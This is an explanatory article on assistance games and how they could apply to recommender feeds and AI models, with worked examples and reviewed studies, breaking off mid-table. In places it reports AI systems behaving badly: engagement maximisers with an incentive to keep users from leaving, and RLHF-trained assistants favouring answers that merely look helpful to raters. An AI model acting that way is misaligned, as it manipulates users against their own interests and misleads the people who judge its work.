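# Assistance Objectives in Recommender Systems and Personal Assistants

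## What an assistance objective is

An assistance objective gives a machine the goal of bringing about as much as possible of what a person wants, when the machine has to infer what that is from what the person does and says. The machine also has to act sensibly while that evidence is incomplete. The formal setting is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. Researchers have mostly studied such games in small simulated worlds. Recommender systems, which select posts, videos or songs for someone, and personal assistants, which answer requests and carry out tasks, are in daily use and raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

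A system with an assistance objective picks whatever has the highest expected reward for the person, given what it has learned about her, and it uses clicks and ratings only as evidence about that reward. Most recommender systems and personal assistants have a different aim, such as maximising engagement or approval. A system that maximises engagement picks whatever it predicts will draw the most recorded behaviour, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. A system that maximises approval produces whatever a user or a paid rater is likely to judge favourably. All three might choose the same video or write the same answer, but their choices differ when someone clicks on things she later regrets or praises an answer that is wrong.

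The case for the third aim comes largely from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes a "standard model" of AI in which people write down an objective and the machine optimises it. Russell objects that people can seldom write the objective down completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as a chessboard, and that a more capable machine will pursue a faulty objective more effectively. He proposes leaving the objective open and requiring the machine to find out what it is.

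### The game

The definition here follows Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, a paper on training an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. An assistance game consists of:

- a set S of states of the world;
- two sets of actions, Aᴴ for the person (H for human) and Aᴿ for the machine (R for robot);
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, of which one, θ, is the true one and fixes what this person wants;
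- a shared reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), a number that depends on the state, both actions and θ;
- a rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) that gives the probability of each next state;
- a starting distribution p(s₁, θ), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with an initial state s₁ and reward parameters θ drawn from the starting distribution. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both the person and the machine observe the state, act, and receive the same reward, and then the game moves to the next state. θ can be anything that encodes the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in a programming task, θ could be the set of tests that the finished code should pass.

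Each player follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The person's policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) may depend on θ. The machine's policy πᴿ(aᴿ | h) may depend only on h, the history of states and actions so far. The quantity to maximise is the expected total of discounted rewards:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

Both players share the same J. As Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, even though neither is written into the game as a goal. The machine can share the person's reward function without copying her desires. In their example, a machine that watches someone in the morning should learn to fetch her a cup of coffee but should not end up wanting one itself.

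### How behaviour becomes evidence

The machine's belief b is a probability distribution over θ. To update it, the machine needs a user model, which is an assumption about how a person with given reward parameters behaves. When the person takes action aᴴ in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

bₜ₊₁(θ) = bₜ(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴₜ | sₜ, θ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible θ, so the probabilities add up to one. The update raises the probability of values of θ that make the observed action likely and lowers the probability of the rest.

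What an assistant infers from a click depends heavily on its user model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Someone is looking for a file that is equally likely to be in either of two folders, and she clicks towards the first. If the user model gives that click a probability of 80% when the file is in the first folder and 10% when it is in the second, the assistant's estimate that the file is in the first folder rises from 50% to about 89%. If the model assumes she clicks carelessly, with probabilities of 50% and 40%, the same click raises the estimate only to about 56%.

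In a common user model, the person is roughly rational. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) starts from a model in which the probability of an action, given the person's goal, is proportional to exp(K · Q), where Q is the value of the action if she acts well afterwards. At K = 0, she acts at random and her behaviour carries no information about her goal. When K is large, she almost always takes the best action. Trusting behaviour more does not always help. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied a similar setting in a simulation, the machine lost the least reward at intermediate values, because a strictly optimal person would behave identically under many different values of θ. In other user models, an impulsive self makes some of the choices.

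Uncertainty about the objective changes a machine's behaviour mainly when the machine can expect to learn more about what the person wants. It then has reason to ask first, or to delay a step that it could not undo. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if no more evidence can arrive, the machine should simply maximise reward for the average θ under its belief. Russell argues that this averaging is invalid when more evidence about the person's wants may still arrive.

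### From two players to one

Solving the game for both players at once is hard, partly because each player's best policy depends on the other's. Many researchers therefore fix the user model and look only for the machine's best response to it.

The person then stops being a player. Her next action becomes a random event whose probabilities depend on the state and on θ, and the machine can fold that event into the workings of the world:

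P(s′ | s, aᴿ, θ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), summed over her possible actions aᴴ

Once the human's policy is fixed, the assistant is the only decision-maker, in a world with a hidden component, θ, that stays constant while the human's actions give clues to it. This is a kind of partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues call it an assistance POMDP and credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that solving it is equivalent to finding the best response to a fixed human policy. Standard planning and learning methods for POMDPs then apply, at least in principle. Fern and colleagues proved that a closely related problem is PSPACE-complete even when actions have perfectly predictable effects, which means that no efficient general method for solving it is known.

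Fixing the user model also makes it less realistic, because a person who knows that the machine is learning from her has reason to act differently from what the model predicts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a two-move game in which a person and a machine make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

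Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she likes staples slightly better. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A machine that takes this choice at face value infers only that θ is below one half, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the machine infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each gives her a higher total whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

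So what the machine should infer from an action depends on what the person would have done if she had wanted something else, and her best action depends in turn on what the machine already believes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies the belief's dependence on the person's entire policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues leave it out for simplicity and let the person's policy depend only on the state and θ. This is probably a fair approximation for a new user who ignores the assistant, but a worse one for someone who has learned over a year of working with it how it reacts.

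Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the two-player version also reduces to a POMDP, in which an imaginary coordinator gives both players their policies before the person learns θ. They concede that nobody can program a real person this way. The number of actions the coordinator must choose among also grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed an exponential factor from the computation and the need to assume that the person is perfectly rational. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues have since given what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version that the same pair plays repeatedly.

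### Where the idea came from

Fern and colleagues began with office software. In their "hidden-goal" problem, the user has one goal from a known list, and the assistant sees the user's actions but never the goal. In one test, 12 computer science graduate students moved through a grid of rooms to fetch an object while an assistant opened doors for them. The assistant cut the number of actions they needed by a little over half. Opening doors at random would have cut it by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut it by 78%.

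They also tried the method on a real task, predicting which folder someone wants when opening or saving a file. On 810 recorded requests across 226 folders, their method needed 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 1.37 for an earlier prediction program and 2.6 for the Windows default. Part of the gain came from treating the user's refusal of the first suggestions as evidence and revising the next ones accordingly. The requests were real, but the clicks came from a simulated user who always took the shortest route, which favours any method that assumes near-rational behaviour.

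A second line of work came from concern about advanced AI. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour, assumes that it is close to optimal, and works out which reward function would explain it. According to a later essay, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, people at the time discussed a naive plan for making AI safe: apply this method to a huge record of human behaviour, recover a reward function for human values, and train an AI to maximise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw a flaw in only observing the person, because the most efficient way to do a task is often a poor way to teach it. Someone teaching a machine to make coffee should explain the steps and show where the spare beans are, even though this slows down the brewing. Fern and colleagues had modelled the person as part of the environment, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled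 her as a player in a game with the machine. They called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and it was later called an "assistance game". In simulations with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the machine estimated the reward more accurately from demonstrations that a program had designed to teach than from demonstrations that simply collected as much reward as possible. No people took part, so the result supports the logic of teaching but doesn't show how well real users teach.

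Russell brought the idea to a wide readership in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as three principles for the designers of AI systems. The first is that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. The second is that it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and the third is that the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The three principles correspond closely to the formal game's shared reward, hidden θ and user model, respectively.

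*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises a fundamental objection, that the approach replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with the problem of specifying a prior, the distribution over reward functions that the machine starts from. The objection is serious because, under Bayes' rule, a goal that starts with probability zero keeps probability zero whatever the person does. Fern and colleagues admit that their assistant needs a list of possible goals that it cannot learn from observation. But specifying a prior is less demanding than specifying a single reward function, because the designer only has to include the right one and give it enough probability for the machine to identify it from evidence. That is easy when the choice is among 226 folders, but nobody has a complete list of what a person might want from a conversation or a feed.

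### Recommenders and assistants as they are now

A recommender on a large platform works in stages. The first, candidate generation, cuts a stock of possibly millions of items to about 500 that might interest the user, according to *Recommended Selves* (2026). A ranker then scores each candidate, and a last step adjusts the list as a whole, for instance to keep it varied. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes the score as typically a prediction of engagement. On social media it is usually a weighted sum, in which the program multiplies the estimated probability of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results. The social network X released the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the feed's model uses a user's history of likes,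 replies, time spent, blocks and mutes to predict both welcome reactions, such as replying, sharing or lingering, and unwelcome ones, such as muting and reporting. The operator, the company that runs the system, decides what the score should reward. The weights determine how much a reply counts compared with a like, but nothing in the sum represents θ or what either reaction reveals about the person.

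To build a language-model assistant, developers first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. The next stage is often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters judge the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the assistant towards responses that the second model scores highly. The operator then builds a product around the finished model. The product sends the model the conversation so far with each new message, may keep a memory of facts about the user between conversations, and provides tools that let the assistant search the web, run code or send an email. Memory adds to the evidence about what the user wants, usually called intent in this setting. Tools make a wrong guess about intent more serious, because the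 assistant can act on it before the user has read it.

Laidlaw and colleagues see two faults in the approval objective that RLHF gives an assistant. Raters can be fooled, so training may favour responses that only look helpful. Raters who judge one response at a time also tend to favour a confident answer over a question about what the user meant. The second fault seems easier to repair, because an operator can have raters judge whole conversations. That wouldn't fix the first fault, because a rater who can't tell that an answer is wrong won't be any more able to tell after reading a long exchange.

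Recommenders and assistants both have to infer what people want from limited evidence. A recommender may record that someone watched a video to the end, but not whether they enjoyed it, were outraged by it or fell asleep. To compensate, it uses data from other people. *Recommended Selves* describes social media ranking as based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. An assistant receives a request in words, which carry more information than a click, but a ten-word request still leaves out most of the details that matter to the user.

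Recommender systems and personal assistants also affect the person they observe. A feed determines what its user can click on, and an assistant's first answer shapes the user's next question. An assistance game can represent this influence, because the machine's actions change the state in which the person acts. But the basic game does not allow the person's reward parameters, θ, to change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define these parameters as static, and Fern and colleagues assume that the assistant cannot affect the user's goal. That is reasonable for someone looking for a file, but much less so for someone who reads the same feed every day for years. Russell argues that content-selection algorithms that maximise clicks will learn to make people click more predictably, and he lists the changeability of human preferences among the open problems of his own approach.

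## Content recommendation written as an assistance game

Most parts of a feed have a counterpart in an assistance game. The state s is the user's situation and history: the time of day, her device, what the feed has already shown her and how she responded. The system's action aᴿ is usually the next list of items, though it could also be a question or no list at all. Her action aᴴ may be a click, a skip, a tap on "hide", a search, an answer, or leaving. The reward parameters θ determine how much each item would be worth to her in each situation. If θ covers only what she wants from this visit, the game is short and the assumption that θ never changes is more plausible.

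Researchers at Google and YouTube had already formalised most of these elements for another purpose. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a recommender that shows a fixed number of items at a time. The user picks one of them, or a "null item" that stands for choosing nothing, and then either asks for another list or ends the session. However, the reward is the user's engagement. The system plans for the long term, and in a live test on YouTube's home page it produced more engagement than a system that considered only the immediate response. So planning further ahead does not by itself give a recommender an assistance objective, and may only make it better at keeping people watching.

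Treating recommendation as a game does not make it an assistance game either. *Collaborative Competitive filtering II* (2012) sets up one game per user, with the recommender as the only seller in a market and the user as a buyer, and looks for the recommendations that maximise the system's payoff rather than a shared reward.

| Element | In a feed with an assistance objective | In an ordinary ranker |
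|---|---|---|
| State | Her situation and history | The same, as input to predictions |
| System's action | A list, a question or no list | A list |
| User's action | Evidence about θ | A reaction to predict |
| User model | Probability of each action, given θ | Probability of each reaction, given her history |
| Reward | What the outcome is worth to her | A weighted sum of predicted reactions |
| Belief over θ | Updated after every action | None |
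| Her leaving | Can be the best outcome | The end of engagement |

### What an ordinary ranker lacks

A ranker's predictions express uncertainty only about what the user will do. The ranker may give two people the same 30% chance of clicking on a video when one would enjoy it and the other would click out of boredom. A belief over θ could separate these cases. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process for Recommender Systems* (2016) models a user's actions as depending probabilistically on hidden states, and has the system keep a distribution over those states. This distribution is a belief about what the user wants only if the hidden states also determine what each item is worth to her.

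An ordinary ranker also doesn't choose items in order to learn. Some deployed systems do, often using Thompson sampling. The system keeps a belief about how often each item succeeds, draws one random value from each belief, and shows the item with the highest draw. An item with little data will sometimes draw a high value, which lets the system find out how it performs. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a live test of a variant on thumbnail images for millions of users. The usual starting belief gives a new item a 50% chance of success, which is far too high on most platforms and wastes users' attention on weak items. The variant lets the operator set the probability that a new item beats the current best. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) describes a live system that picks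 ten comments for each user from a pool of 50 titles, using starting beliefs from a language model. Both systems choose items partly to learn how well the items perform, which in the comment system means how often people click on them, but neither has a belief about what the person wants.

Designers most easily overlook the user's option to leave. A system that maximises engagement over a session gets no more reward once the user leaves, so it has an incentive to prevent that. An assistance objective also counts the value of the user's time away from the feed. The designer has to put a number on that value, or the system will rank any item with a reward above zero over stopping. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) handles a similar problem for conversational assistants by subtracting a penalty for both sides' actions from the value of the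 result and letting either side end the exchange.

### A late-night example

In an example with invented numbers, a user opens a feed late at night. The system assigns a probability of 0.6 that she wants light videos and 0.4 that she has come back for an article she saved that morning. If she wants the article, the videos are worth −4, because she will watch them anyway and regret it.

| System's action | Worth if she wants videos (0.6) | Worth if she wants the article (0.4) | Expected value |
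|---|---|---|---|
| Show videos | 3 | −4 | 0.2 |
| Show the article | 1 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Ask, then show what she names | 3 | 5 | 3.8, less 0.5 for the interruption = 3.3 |

If the system doesn't ask her a question, the article is the better choice, even though she probably wants videos. A system that acted only on the most likely hypothesis would choose the videos, because it would ignore how bad they are if that hypothesis is false. A system that ranked items by viewing time would also choose the videos, assuming she would watch them for 40 minutes whether or not she wanted them and finish the article in ten.

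Asking is better still if she answers reliably. If her answer matches what she wants with probability r, the expected value of asking is 4.8r − 1.5, which exceeds 2.6 only when r is above about 85%. A tired person who taps the nearest button may not be that reliable.

Now suppose the system shows the article without asking, and she skips it at once. The user model says that she would do this with probability 0.5 if she wanted videos and 0.1 if she wanted the article. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants videos becomes

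0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.88

The videos are now worth 2.18 on average and the article 1.47, so the system should switch. The videos only become the better choice once their probability passes 9/11, or about 82%, so weaker evidence would not have justified switching. Asking would still be worth more, at 2.74, because a 12% chance of showing her something she will regret is a serious risk.

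*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), which deals with assistants for people with limited rationality, treats a proposal as an intervention and the user's response as evidence. Here, showing the article is the intervention and the user's skip is the evidence. How informative the skip is depends on the user model. If she skips the first item every night out of habit, the skip is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the belief stays at 0.6 and the article remains the better choice. If she has learned that a quick skip brings up videos, she may be using it as a command.

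The table also leaves out sleep. If going to bed were worth 4 to her in either case, the feed's best action would be to stop. Stopping would be better even than asking the question, which would have a net expected value of 3.9.

The arithmetic is easy because the table supplies the numbers. A real system would have to estimate how much the videos are worth to someone who came for the article, which a log of clicks and viewing times does not record. If that estimate were wrong, the system would recommend the wrong thing even if it solved the game perfectly.

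### What blocks an exact solution

A ranker that shows ten of 500 candidates can choose among about 2.5 × 10²⁰ combinations, even ignoring order. Ie and colleagues make it efficient to find the best list by computing a list's long-term value from the long-term values of its individual items, under assumptions about how people choose from lists. This method is less suited to an assistance objective, because the items a user passes over are also evidence of what the user wants. For example, choosing a cookery video over the news is different evidence from choosing it over another cookery video.

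The number of possible histories multiplies with each round the system plans ahead. If the system had only 500 lists to choose from and the user only five ways to respond, ten rounds would produce about 10³⁴ possible histories. A person who opens a feed every day for a year goes through thousands of rounds.

The system would also need a separate belief for every user, and would have to update it before showing the next list. If θ had only two possible values, as in the example, a belief would be a single number, but representing realistic wants would take far more values. Laidlaw and colleagues note that earlier work had solved games with about ten possible values of θ or fewer, whereas their house-building game has about 10⁴⁰⁰. Their result shows that a game with a very large set of goals can be solved when the goals have a regular structure, but what people want from a feed has no comparably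 clear structure.

If the user also adapts to the system, computational complexity limits how much reward an algorithm can guarantee, and faster computers would not remove this limit. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, ten possible preferences, five user actions and 500 lists already allow about 3 × 10²⁰ pairs of policies. They prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best pair's long-run reward. Their own algorithms achieve this guarantee. The limit applies to the worst case over all such games, so a particular feed might be easier.

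### Approximations that remain

One way to shorten the calculation is to look only one step ahead. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, do this for a recommender that asks questions, and their model is probably the closest that recommender research has come to the assistance game. An item is a list of numerical attributes, and a user's utility for it is the sum of those attributes, each multiplied by a personal weight. The weights play the part of θ. The system starts from a belief based on other users, asks which of a few items the person prefers, and updates by Bayes' rule. It picks the question q with the highest expected value of information:

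EVOI(q; b) = Σᵣ P(r | q, b) · V(bᵣ) − V(b)

Here V(b) is the expected utility of the best recommendation under belief b, r is a possible answer, and bᵣ is the belief after that answer. In the late-night example, the value is 3.8 − 2.6 = 1.2, which exceeds the cost of 0.5. This measure gives higher value to questions whose answers could change the recommendation. A question chosen only to reduce uncertainty might settle which of two kinds of music she likes less, even though the system would never play her either.

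Even this one-step version is too slow if the program checks every question, because a catalogue of a million items contains about 500 billion pairs to compare. Vendrov and colleagues therefore have the program create imaginary items with any mixture of attributes, improve them using the same gradient methods that train neural networks, and then replace each with the nearest real item. Because the method looks only one question ahead, it can't identify a question that is useful only when a second one follows it.

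Another approximation replaces θ with a small set of intents, or with a compact code for them. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes live tests on YouTube of a system that predicts whether a user wants creators they have not watched before or familiar ones. The system adjusts the mix of recommendations to match, and its engineers retrain the intent model every six hours.

*Latent User Intent Modeling for Sequential Recommenders* (Chang, Karatzoglou and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that learns users' intents from data at Google. The model compresses a user's context and recent behaviour, such as her clicks and searches in the past 15 minutes, into a probability distribution over a hidden variable z. It is trained to predict her behaviour in the next 15 minutes from z. For each request, the system draws one value of z and feeds it to the recommender. In a three-week live experiment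 on a platform with billions of users, a measure of overall enjoyment rose by 0.07% (95% confidence interval 0.02% to 0.11%), and the number of different topics people engaged with rose by 0.10%. Google then put the model into production.

This comes close to a belief over what a user wants from a visit, but z is whatever predicts what she does in the next quarter of an hour. If she reliably watches videos that she regrets, a model that predicts this has met its objective. Chang and colleagues also left the recommender's training objective unchanged, and their system doesn't ask questions or choose items to learn about z. The gains are too small to show whether modeling intent better would help much, although they may still matter commercially on a platform of that size.

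### Withholding items of doubtful value

A filter is simpler still, because it keeps the ordinary ranker and only withholds items that might leave the user worse off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) tests two such filters in a simulation of people choosing where to go after work. The net utility of an outing is the benefit of the activity minus the cost of travel, plus a random term. One filter admits a place only if its net utility has at least probability α of being nonnegative. The other admits a place only if its expected regret, the shortfall from the best available option, stays below a ceiling.

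The late-night example shows how the filters differ. The probability filter depends on how likely a loss is, regardless of its size. The videos have a 60% chance of being worth more than zero, so they pass this filter at α = 0.6, and ranking by viewing time would then put them first. Their expected regret is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, compared with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for the article, so a regret ceiling of 2 would remove the videos but keep the article.

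The simulated city was an 18 × 18 grid with 250 inhabitants. Each had a personality profile and one of five ways of deciding, from maximising utility to repeating the last choice. The recommenders learned from feedback for 59 days, and Uğurel and Yabe measured the outcome on day 60 and averaged it over five runs. They also included a recommender with access to each person's true preferences.

| Recommender | Mean utility per trip | Trips with negative utility | People worse off than with no recommender | Suggestions withheld |
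|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | – | 100% |
| Standard | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% | 33.2% |
| Probability filter, α = 0.3 | 0.214 | 25.6% | 31.4% | 56.3% |
| Probability filter, α = 0.6 | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% | 62.0% |
| Regret filter | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% | 45.4% |
| All-knowing | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% | 40.9% |

The standard recommender did barely better than no recommender, and the difference was smaller than the variation between its runs. It left almost as many people worse off (39.7%) as better off (43.8%). Adding the filters more than doubled its mean utility. Uğurel and Yabe write that this closes about two-thirds of the gap to the all-knowing recommender and cuts the share of people harmed by roughly 30%, but by their own figures it closes about half the gap and cuts the share by about 20%. Even the all-knowing recommender left more than a quarter of people worse off,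 because it ignored road congestion and what people would have chosen without it.

A filter that is too strict rejects so many suggestions that the average outcome gets worse. The average outcome is pμ + (1 − p)U₀, where p is the chance that some suggestion survives the filter, μ is the mean utility of the surviving suggestions, and U₀ is the utility people get by choosing for themselves. Raising the threshold increases μ but lowers p. Uğurel and Yabe derive a single best threshold from this formula, under assumptions that include normally distributed uncertainty. In the simulation, the probability filter's results peaked at two thresholds, 0.3 and 0.6, but with only five runs per setting, the dip between them may well be noise.

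The recommenders ranked in the same order by mean utility in 34 of 35 checks with other parameter settings. But the simulated travellers report how satisfied they were after each outing they accept, which few users of a feed do. The filters also estimate the same kind of utility that the simulation uses to score them. So the result shows that withholding doubtful items can help when the system has a roughly correct model of what people value and gets honest feedback. It does not show whether a company could build such a model from the data it has.

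### What operators do instead

No deployed recommender is publicly known to solve an assistance game, even approximately. The nearest published case is the intent model that Google put into production, but it lacks most elements of an assistance game. Operators disclose only part of what they run, so an unpublished system could exist, though nothing in the published research suggests that one does.

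Operators have corrected their objectives by hand. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, reviewed cases from large platforms and found a common pattern. Designers identify a problem and name it, such as "clickbait". They find a way to measure it, usually by training a model on examples people have labelled or on signals such as reports and survey answers. Then they adjust the recommender so that users see less of the problem, or more of something desirable. They can add the new measure to the training objective, favour product changes that improve it, or move and remove individual items as the system serves them.

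Designers have revised recommender rewards more than once to deal with clickbait. Early recommenders rewarded clicks and so favoured misleading headlines. Yahoo and Facebook added the time people spent on a page after clicking, and Facebook also compared clicks with shares. These simple measures missed too much, and Facebook and Flipboard later trained models on clickbait that people had labelled. In assistance-game terms, the designers do the learning here, by noticing that the reward is wrong and writing a better one for all users at once.

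Stray and colleagues call this practice fundamentally reactive. Designers deal with problems one at a time, often after the problems have become widespread, and each fix can take months or years. A fix may also cause a new problem. For example, replacing clicks with time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Because somebody at the company has to notice a problem first, the process favours issues that affect the designers and their acquaintances, along with the designers' own moral views.

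They propose four directions for improvement:

- **Better measures.** Public policy already uses sets of well-being indicators that combine people's reports with statistics. Recommender research could adapt them and agree on standard tests for each field.
- **Participation.** The people affected would help to design and run the system. In one project, drivers, donors, recipients and staff of a food-donation service each built a model of their own views, and the models voted on how to allocate deliveries. The researchers reported a better distribution, which participants saw as fairer.
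- **Interactive value learning.** The system would learn what users value through continuing interaction. Stray and colleagues observe that the worst side effects come from feeds with endless scrolling or autoplay, where users express little, and that many of the problems ease in search and shopping, where they say more clearly what they want.
- **Informed, deliberate judgement.** A platform might show someone a summary of her past month's use, give her time to reflect, and ask how well it matched her goals.

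Interactive value learning is the closest of these proposals to an assistance objective, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped to introduce assistance games, co-wrote the paper. The other proposals address what the definition of an assistance game assumes or leaves open. It assumes a single person with a reward worth maximising, and it doesn't specify whether her behaviour should count as much as her later opinion of it. A year later, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, by Stray and co-authors from organisations including Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, still listed feedback beyond behaviour, long-term outcomes and controls that people actually use among the open problems.

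## When behaviour misstates what people want

People often do things they do not want to do, and a system that learns from behaviour needs a user model that allows for this. The user in the late-night example would have watched the videos and regretted it. A system that assumed she wanted whatever she watched would have shown her more of them, even if its only aim was to serve her.

### Three kinds of preference

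A revealed preference is what an observer infers that someone wants from her choices. A stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. A considered preference is what she endorses after reflecting with the relevant information, often in hindsight. All three agree if she orders the same coffee every day, says she likes it and never regrets it, but they differ in the cases below.

| Case | Revealed | Stated | Considered |
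|---|---|---|---|
| A viewer watches past midnight and regrets it | More videos | Bed by eleven, or one more video, depending on when someone asks | To have stopped earlier |
| A person avoids gambling content but sometimes watches it when it appears | Some gambling content | None | None |
| A reader asks for serious news but never opens it | Anything else | Serious news | Unclear |

The viewer's regret the next morning is better evidence of her preferences than what she said the day before, because she now knows what the evening was like and how it affected her. The evidence is still imperfect, because in the morning she feels the tiredness but no longer feels the enjoyment. She may also regret only the last hour, so a system would be wrong to conclude that she wants no videos at all.

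The person avoiding gambling watches betting clips, but she has also muted a betting account, so her behaviour is evidence of both preferences. A score built from recorded reactions may well favour the clips, since she mutes an account once but watches for many minutes. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional responses, especially when the signals are very numerous. Her request matches what she endorses on reflection, so the system should follow it. If she has avoided gambling so successfully that her record contains none, a system that picks items in order to learn would have a reason to show her a betting clip and see what she does. That experiment could be the very harm she wanted to avoid, so the system must act on her request before any behaviour confirms it.

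Stated preferences can mislead too. The reader may ask for serious news because a well-informed person would, or she may mean it and still pick something easier most evenings. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) reports that the first DVD one of its authors ordered from Netflix was *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours. The author returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. So the request had been sincere, but a service that sent only films of that kind would have had a customer who watched nothing. Neither the news reader's request nor her clicks are enough to show what she wants. It would help to know whether she is glad afterwards on the rare days when she does read a serious article.

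### How the usual user model reads compulsion

The exponential model that Fern and colleagues used for their office assistant is also the most common model of imperfect choice in machine learning and alignment research, according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Researchers call it Boltzmann rationality. For two options, a and b, with expected utilities U(a) and U(b), it implies that

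ln(P(a) / P(b)) = K · (U(a) − U(b))

where K is again how reliably she picks the better option. With K = 1, an option that is better by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely, and one that is better by 2 is about 7.4 times as likely. To infer preferences, the system runs the formula backwards, from how often she chooses something to how much she likes it.

Suppose a viewer goes on to another video 90% of the time. With K = 1, the system estimates that another video is worth 2.2 more to her than stopping. If the operator then switches on autoplay and she continues 99% of the time, the estimate more than doubles to 4.6, even though the only change is that stopping is harder. Assuming that she chooses more carelessly increases the error. With K = 0.5, the same 99% implies a difference of 9.2, because a careless chooser would have to like the videos even more to pick them so consistently.

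Starting from the right belief doesn't help for long either. Suppose the system considers two possibilities, that another video is worth 1 more to her than stopping or 1 less, and starts out 99% sure she would rather stop. With K = 1, each further video multiplies the odds that she wants more by about 2.7. After ten in a row, the system is 99.6% sure that she wants more. K allows for random mistakes, which tend to average out over many choices, but compulsion pushes her the same way every time, so more data makes the system more confident of the wrong answer.

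An obvious fix is to build known human errors into the user model, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such a list might leave out an important bias. A system could instead learn people's errors along with their preferences. However, they cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that behaviour alone cannot rule out absurd explanations, such as that people consistently choose what they like least. A rule that favours simpler explanations does not rule them out either. The system therefore needs some assumption about how people go wrong that comes from outside the data.

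Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour assuming "resource rationality", in which apparent mistakes come from a sensible use of limited time and attention. This assumption gives more weight to decisions that a person makes after longer deliberation. Setting a bedtime limit for the app would therefore count for much more than letting the next video start, which takes no thought.

### A user with two systems

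Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, analyse what happens when people make some of their choices on impulse. They compare an operator to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Refilling it would probably have been right if it had held salad.

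Their user consists of an impulsive "system 1" and a deliberate, forward-looking "system 2". They borrow the labels from psychology but do not rely on the theory behind them. She goes through a stream of items one at a time, and three numbers describe the content:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more;
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants another;
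- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case she goes straight on to the next without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

Each item also costs her what she could have been doing instead, which is worth 1.

A session has two phases. While system 2 still wants more, she continues whichever system is in charge, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but she can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average. The expected length of a session is therefore

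L = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and her expected net utility is v/(1 − q) − L. System 2 foresees all this, and she stays away if the result would be negative.

Take v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, and let the content become more moreish:

| p | Length if she visits | Net utility if she visits | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | Visits |
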